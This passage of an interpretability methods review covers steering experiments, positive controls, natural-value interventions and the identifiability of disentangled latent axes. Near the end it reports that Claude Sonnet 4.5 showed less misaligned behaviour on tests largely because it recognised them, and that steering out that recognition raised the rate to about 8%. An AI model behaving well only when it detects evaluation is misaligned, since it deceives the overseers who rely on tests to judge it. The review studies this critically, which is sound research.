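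The contrast illustrates why reading a direction and setting it are different tests, but the evidence is exploratory. The preregistered test used prompts that the models already answered almost perfectly, which left little room for an effect, so Cacioli repeated it with harder ones. The effect in layer 23 is 0.001 in the table but 0.011 in the text, and only the second figure fits the reported ratio. A second model showed a much smaller difference between layers, with ratios of 2.85 and 2.29. There were also only ten random directions, so even if the real direction beats all of them, a test based on its rank can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

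A positive control can be just as important. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They trained probes to predict which candidate answer the model would mention next and which it would finally choose. To test whether the model used this information, they steered activations along the probe's gradient by 40% of the activation vector's length.

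In Han and colleagues' positive control, steering the model towards a different candidate at the position of the final answer changed none of 400 answers. The code was altering the activations, since steering at other positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But if the method can't change an answer even at the answer position, a null result elsewhere is uninformative. Han and colleagues followed their prespecified rule and called the steering result uninterpretable. Testing the positive control at a range of strengths might have shown whether the strength was too low or the direction was wrong.

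They then tried a cruder intervention, replacing the whole activation vector just before the model mentioned one candidate with the vector from just before it mentioned another. The model's next mention switched to the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. A vector from a random position in the same text switched the next mention to the second candidate in 8.6% of cases, and random noise of matching size did so in 0.3%. A vector from another mention of the original candidate left that candidate in place 98% of the time. These controls show that the effect depends on the candidate and not merely on disturbing the activations. However, a full vector contains everything the model needs to produce its next token, so the result can't identify a single dimension that controls the choice.

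### Discrete outputs

A language model's text can stay the same while its internal state changes. Suppose a model must choose between two words, the first word's score is 2 points higher, and each unit of shift in a latent closes the gap by 0.5. If the model always picks the higher-scoring word, its output stays the same up to a shift of 4 and then switches. The probability of the second word, however, rises smoothly from 12% at no shift to 27% at a shift of 2 and 50% at 4. A sweep that records only the chosen word would show no effect up to a shift of 4 and then a sudden change.

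Classifiers behave the same way. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) gradually suppressed a feature that an image classifier used to recognise churches, and accuracy on churches held steady before dropping sharply.

The best evidence from a generative model comes from *Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models* (Wang, November 2026), which adapted a language model to predict the acidity of molecules. Wang moved the model's internal state from one molecule to another in 20 steps and recorded the prediction of a small network attached to that state. For all 38 pairs of molecules, the prediction rose or fell without reversing. The largest step typically accounted for 5.1% of the total change, compared with 5% if all steps were equal, so the prediction changed at a nearly constant rate.

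The decoded text responded much less reliably. In a separate test, Wang made 40 interventions aimed at a target acidity. Only 18 changed the model's written prediction, and 12 moved it closer to the target. The predictions were written to one decimal place, so rounding could hide small internal changes. Because the two tests used different interventions, they don't show that the same movement was smooth inside the model but ineffective in its text.

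Changing the molecule itself was harder. Wang adjusted the model's inputs until its internal state almost exactly matched a target, but this changed only one of 80 generated structures (the abstract reports no changes). With random sampling and a fixed seed, it changed none. Adding the shift directly to the internal state also changed none at any of four strengths. Even the strongest shift was typically only 1.6% of the state's length, so larger shifts might still work, and Wang limits the conclusion accordingly.

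The internal readout needs a positive control too. Wang trained a separate network to propose a shift for a requested change in acidity, then compared the size of the predicted change with the request. The correlation between the two was −0.02 with a linear readout fitted afterwards and 0.585 with the model's own prediction network. The linear readout had little chance of succeeding, because its direction was almost perpendicular to the real differences between molecules. But the model's own network had a correlation of only −0.09 when Wang tested it on those real differences, so 0.585 is weak evidence that the shifts have the right size.

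In a latent sweep, the best approach is to record both the text the model generates and the probabilities it assigns to a fixed piece of text. Fixing the text prevents one early change from altering everything that follows. If the text must be sampled, reusing the random seed at each step of the sweep serves the same purpose as fixed noise in a diffusion model.

### Intervention success and coherence

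A strong enough intervention can produce the intended word but make the rest of the text incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues measured both effects by steering four language models towards ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, on open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

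To compare methods with different units, they expressed each dose as the length of the change in the activation vector divided by the vector's original length. Success rose with dose and then levelled off, while high doses led to repetition. At a dose of 0.9, an SAE latent for yoga produced a strange but readable story about a yoga class in the jungle. At 1.2, the model repeated the same few words. Another method produced a line consisting almost entirely of the word "yoga", which would count as a complete success if the output were scored only on its topic.

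Bhalla and colleagues plotted coherence against success. The best methods, the logit lens and a variant of it, succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of the model's normal level. Both use the model's own output weights for each word as directions. SAEs did worse, and asking the model to discuss the topic did better than any of the internal interventions.

The test gives the logit lens an advantage, since its directions raise the probability of the word that counts as success. Some SAE failures may also come from bad labels. One latent labelled as coffee sometimes responded to beans, so the test could have counted a strong and consistent effect as a failure. The ranking may also not hold for newer SAEs, which *Steering LLMs?* argues can outperform simple baselines. For any method, the success rate should be reported with the coherence at the same dose,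 because a higher dose can increase success while reducing coherence.

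## What a measured effect shows about interpretable structure

Suppose a VAE trained on hospital records has a latent dimension that raises both the drug dose and the risk of death in the records it generates. The response is strong and linear, and the sweep stays within a sensible range. An analyst might make four claims about this dimension, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a sweep contributes |
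|---|---|---|
| The generated risk depends on this coordinate | The output changes when only this coordinate changes | All of it, for the anchors and range tested |
| The model uses the coordinate this way on real patients | The same effect at values and combinations that real records have | Most of it, if the sweep stays among encoded records |
| The coordinate stands for the dose | Dose labels, and a test against rival readings | The decoder's half |
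| Higher doses kill patients | A trial, or causal assumptions about the hospital | Almost nothing |

The claim about the drug can be false even if the decoder is perfect. Suppose doctors always give a dose equal to the severity of the illness, and a patient's risk score is twice the severity minus half the dose. The risk in every record is therefore 1.5 times the dose. A decoder that has learned this relationship exactly will raise dose and risk together, although a higher dose would lower any patient's risk. Further sweeps can't reveal the mistake, because the training data contain no patient whose dose differs from the severity.

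### Three levels of causal claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about language models by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Its example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. An associational claim is that a layer's activations predict refusal. An interventional claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt it had complied with. Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher level. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the upper two levels with aspirin. Whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is an interventional question, and whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is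 a counterfactual one.

A sweep is an intervention on the decoder, but for the hospital it only summarizes associations in the records, since nobody changed a patient's dose.

With a deterministic decoder, an experimenter can find out what a given latent vector would have produced with $z_k$ at 2 by setting $z_k$ to 2, keeping everything else the same, and decoding again. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic for such decoders. Counterfactual claims about a patient are still difficult to verify, because the patient can't be treated twice from the same starting point.

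In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. They had to infer the strength of each claim from its verbs. "Encodes", for example, may be meant causally or may just be the field's usual wording, so the result is better evidence of loose vocabulary than of wrong findings. They recommend the term "control handle" for a direction that reliably shifts behaviour. To say that the model represents the corresponding concept, a researcher would also need to show that the direction works on other kinds of input, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions.

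### Effects at natural values

A latent may control a model's output only at values that the model never produces by itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with a published sparse-autoencoder latent that is active when a question names a person, film or other entity unknown to a Gemma language model. Earlier researchers had steered with this latent by adding a vector about twice as long as the activation vector, and the model then declined to answer almost every question about unknown entities. Che and Li reproduced this effect, but found that changing the latent within its natural range had almost no effect on how often the model declined.

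Their main test exchanges values between paired inputs. Installation copies the latent's value from an input that shows the behaviour (the target) into a similar input that does not (the comparison). Removal copies the comparison's value into the target. Suppose the behaviour averages $b_0$ on the comparison inputs, $b_1$ on the targets, and $b_{\text{inst}}$ on the comparison inputs after installation. The share of the natural difference that the feature can produce alone is then

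$$\frac{b_{\text{inst}}-b_0}{b_1-b_0}$$

The share was small for the unknown-entity latent. A separately fitted direction for refusing instructions did have effects at natural values, so the method can detect such effects.

The same test is easy to run on a VAE. Suppose the reconstructions of a neutral face and a smiling face score 0.1 and 0.9 on a smile detector. Copying $z_k$ from the smiling face to the neutral one raises the neutral face's score to 0.3, while sweeping $z_k$ to 3 raises it to 0.9. Changing this dimension alone can produce the full increase in score, but its value in the smiling face accounts for only a quarter of the difference between these two faces, so the rest must involve other dimensions.

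Che and Li also found a set of 147 features that passed. Earlier researchers had linked these features to subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model, such as choosing "is" after "The nurse". Installing the features' natural values reproduced much of the difference between singular and plural subjects, but the size of the effect depended on how the code wrote the values into the model. Two methods produced the preferred verb for almost all pairs, but one reproduced much more of the difference in the verbs' scores, which would not have shown up in a count of correct verbs.

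Each latent dimension can have a natural value while the combination is unnatural, as the correlated dimensions in the discussion of sweep ranges showed. A VAE decoder is still an easier case than a language model, because information about the input can reach the output only through the latent vector.

### Reading a null result

If a sweep changes nothing, the information may still be in the latent vector. Consider two dimensions that are both 0 on the comparison input and both 1 on the target:

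| Output | Share installed by $z_1$ alone | Share removed by $z_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(z_1,z_2)$: either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| $z_1z_2$: both are needed | 0 | 1 |
| $(z_1+z_2)/2$: each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the two dimensions are redundant, so removing $z_1$ alone has no effect. Installing $z_1$ alone has no effect in the second row, because the dimensions interact. Che and Li therefore add a third test, downstream rescue. They disturb the model at an early layer, restore the feature's natural value at a later one, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. They use the larger of the removal and rescue scores as their measure of use, because removal can miss the effect of a redundant feature and rescue can miss the effect of a feature that only works jointly with others.

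Real models don't always fit these simple cases. Che and Li computed a direction in each of two models from the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities. In Gemma, removal had a stronger effect than installation or rescue, which is expected if the behaviour needs several components together. In Llama, installation worked well but removal and rescue had weak effects. Redundancy would explain the weak effect of removal but not of rescue, since restoring one of two redundant components should bring the behaviour back.

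A dimension may also have no effect because the output is saturated. If a pixel's brightness is $\min(1, z_1+z_2)$ and the anchor has $z_2=4$, the pixel stays white for every value of $z_1$ from −3 to 3. From an anchor with $z_2=0$, the same sweep changes the brightness over a large range.

Information about a property can also be spread across so many dimensions that changing any one of them has little visible effect. Suppose a property equals the sum of 100 independent standard normal dimensions divided by 10, which gives it a standard deviation of 1. Sweeping one dimension from −3 to 3 moves the property by only 0.6, and each dimension explains 1% of the property's variance. All 100 sweeps might look like failures even though the dimensions together determine the property exactly.

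Sweeping groups of dimensions and using several anchors will catch many of these cases. But the average KL of a VAE's dimension is better evidence than any sweep of whether the dimension carries information at all, because it is an upper bound on the information the dimension carries about the input. If a dimension has a high KL but no visible effect, the more likely explanation is a problem with the test, or a decoder that doesn't use what the encoder has stored, as in the grey-square example.

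### Why a good fit does not fix the axes

A strong and selective effect can also mislead, because another model with different axes may fit the data equally well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this for a broad class of models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

Let a decoder draw a square with brightness $0.5+0.1z_1$ and a width of $20+4z_2$ pixels, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normals. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees:

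$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Both new coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(z_2)-\mathrm{Var}(z_1))/2=0$, so they are also independent standard normals. A second decoder can undo the rotation before drawing:

$$\text{brightness}=0.5+0.1\,\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \text{width}=20+4\,\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The two models generate exactly the same distribution of squares, but sweeps give different results:

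| Shift of 1 in | Change in brightness | Change in width |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 4 |
| $u_1$ | 0.071 | 2.83 |
| $u_2$ | −0.071 | 2.83 |

The selectivity of $z_1$ and $z_2$ doesn't show that they are the true factors. Suppose the squares are patches of light that a lamp throws on a wall. Turning up the lamp makes the patch brighter and moves its visible edge outward, which is roughly what changing $u_1$ does. Moving the lamp back makes the patch wider and dimmer, which is roughly what changing $u_2$ does. The mixed coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ may then be closer to what caused the pictures. It is impossible to determine which pair is closer from the pictures alone, however many there are.

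The argument holds for any prior with independent continuous dimensions, not only the symmetric normal distribution. One can convert each coordinate to a standard normal through its cumulative distribution function, rotate, and convert back. The prior stays the same, but almost everywhere each new coordinate depends on all the old ones. A plain autoencoder is even less constrained because it has no prior. Joshi and colleagues point out that any invertible remixing of its latent coordinates leaves the reconstruction error unchanged if the decoder undoes it.

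Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings such as regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. Duan and colleagues later ranked models by agreement between training runs, which worked moderately well, so the practical conclusion may be a little too strong, though this doesn't affect the theorem.

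### What can single out the axes

The theorem covers what can be learned from the data distribution alone, without further assumptions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have, and that this structure may lead training to favour some solutions over others.

One such preference is the pressure against rotation, described earlier, that comes from the encoder's independent variances. A worked case shows how strong it can be. Suppose the posterior variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 0.01 and 0.25. After the 45-degree rotation, the correct posterior is strongly correlated, with variances of 0.13 and a covariance of 0.12. The best uncorrelated approximation has a variance of $1/52$ in each dimension, and the loss rises by

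$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.01\times0.25}{(1/52)^2}\approx 0.96 \text{ nats}$$

per input. Training therefore has a reason to prefer the unrotated axes, although both models fit the data equally well. But the preference reflects how the encoder works, and nothing guarantees that the preferred axes match the causes of the data.

Restrictions on the decoder can give firmer guarantees. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by how they act on the output instead of by their distribution, so the factors may be correlated. Their strictest condition is that different factors affect different outputs. If the squares are stored as a table with one column for brightness and one for width, $z_1$ and $z_2$ meet this condition and $u_1$ and $u_2$ do not. Matthes and colleagues prove that a decoder which reproduces the data and meets the condition must recover the true factors,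 provided that:

- the true process meets the condition too;
- no true factor splits into smaller parts that also meet it;
- the decoder has the right number of factors;
- both mappings are smooth and locally invertible.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the factors only up to their order and an invertible change of scale within each one. Equal steps along a recovered coordinate may not be equal steps in the real factor, so the theorem doesn't justify a linearity score.

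Shadows, reflections, transparency and partly hidden objects all break the strict condition in pictures of several objects. Brightness and width affect many of the same pixels even in a picture of one square. Matthes and colleagues therefore also consider weaker conditions, one of which requires the true axes to give the decoder fewer nonzero slopes than any mixed axes (in the table of squares, two instead of four). For factors described by a single number, this condition can fail only if more than half of the affected pixels are shared. Nobody can optimise it directly, so the researchers used a penalty designed for the strict condition in their experiments. The penalty worked when the factors' outputs overlapped a little, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

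Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, assume that the distribution of the factors has sudden jumps, each at a fixed value of one factor whatever the values of the others. For example, many cars might drive just below the speed limit and few just above it, in every lane. A smooth, invertible mapping can bend these jumps but can't remove them, so a model can be trained to line them up with the axes. If every factor has such a jump and the jumps form a suitable grid, this recovers the interval that each factor lies in, though not its position within the interval. A standard normal has no jumps, so the result can't resolve the rotation above.

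On images of two balls whose positions had such jumps, their method, Cliff, had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the true coordinates, compared with 0.61 for a method that assumes factorised support and 0.38 for an additive decoder. On 3DShapes, adding Cliff to a β-VAE gave a DCI disentanglement score of 0.80, against 0.70 for the β-VAE alone. However, Barin Pacela and colleagues chose the settings using the disentanglement score, which requires the true factors, so a user without labels would have to find those settings another way. In their example sweeps from 3DShapes, one dimension still changes several attributes at once.

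Labels and interventional data add information that the original examples lack. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses labels for groups of model behaviours and assumes that, for every concept, some pair of groups differs in that concept alone. On artificial data with two linearly mixed factors, ordinary autoencoding kept all the information about the factors (a DCI informativeness of 1.0) but largely failed to align them with separate latent dimensions (a disentanglement score of 0.30). With the added constraints, both scores were 1.0.

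*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) uses data from interventions and assumes that each one shifts only a few latent dimensions. In simulations with five dimensions, the recovered coordinates correlated with the true ones at 0.94 on average on held-out interventions, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary VAE and 0.63 for a β-VAE. With 20 dimensions, the advantage was smaller (0.76 against 0.47 and 0.55). Data from interventions can only separate factors that the interventions changed separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so the model would leave the two mixed.

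An experimenter can check some of these assumptions in the trained decoder. For instance, a matrix of sweep variances shows whether two dimensions affect the same outputs. The matrix describes only the decoder, so it can't establish whether the process behind the data has the same property.

### Giving a coordinate a name

Even when a coordinate matches one real factor, researchers still have to work out what that factor is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, here the coordinate, from its content, the thing it represents. A sweep changes the vehicle and shows the effects on the output. In the hospital example, those effects fit both "dose" and "severity of illness".

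*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives three requirements for calling activations a representation: they carry information about something, the model uses that information, and they can misrepresent it. The third requirement suggests a way to test what a coordinate represents. Suppose a clerk enters a dose ten times too high for a patient who is barely ill, and the encoder gives the record a high value on the coordinate. If the coordinate represents the recorded dose, the value is correct. If it represents the severity of the illness, the value is wrong, and the error should carry over to other outputs, such as the predicted length of stay. Distinguishing the two interpretations therefore requires records in which the dose doesn't match the severity.

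### Practical control as the standard

Some researchers think useful control is enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. One reason is that networks can compensate for an intervention, which makes clean causal results hard to get. The team now judges methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal.

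Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because the model had become better at recognising them. Researchers computed a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important that the standard tests had missed, even though they only partly understood the model.

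This standard is right for many uses of latent dimensions. A slider for turning heads in photographs needs to work on the photographs people upload and leave the rest of the face alone, whether or not the coordinate "stands for" head angle. Rotated axes are not a major obstacle, because the slider can move along a combination of coordinates. In the example of the squares, raising $u_1$ and lowering $u_2$ by the same amount changes only the brightness.

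Practical success still has to be tested properly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask whether a method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across random seeds and models, and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. They don't expect every study to have an immediate use.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger with the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions of lying, which could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss real deception. Testing the head slider on a large and varied set of photographs answers most of the objection, and users can see any remaining failures.

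The 8% figure needs stronger evidence. Subtracting the vector changed what Claude did, but the new rate estimates its behaviour outside tests only if the subtraction removed Claude's awareness of being tested and no other restraint. The team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random vectors of the same strength would show whether any disturbance of that size raises the rate. Swapping the direction's natural values between prompts the model recognises as tests and similar prompts it does not would show whether the direction affects its ordinary behaviour.
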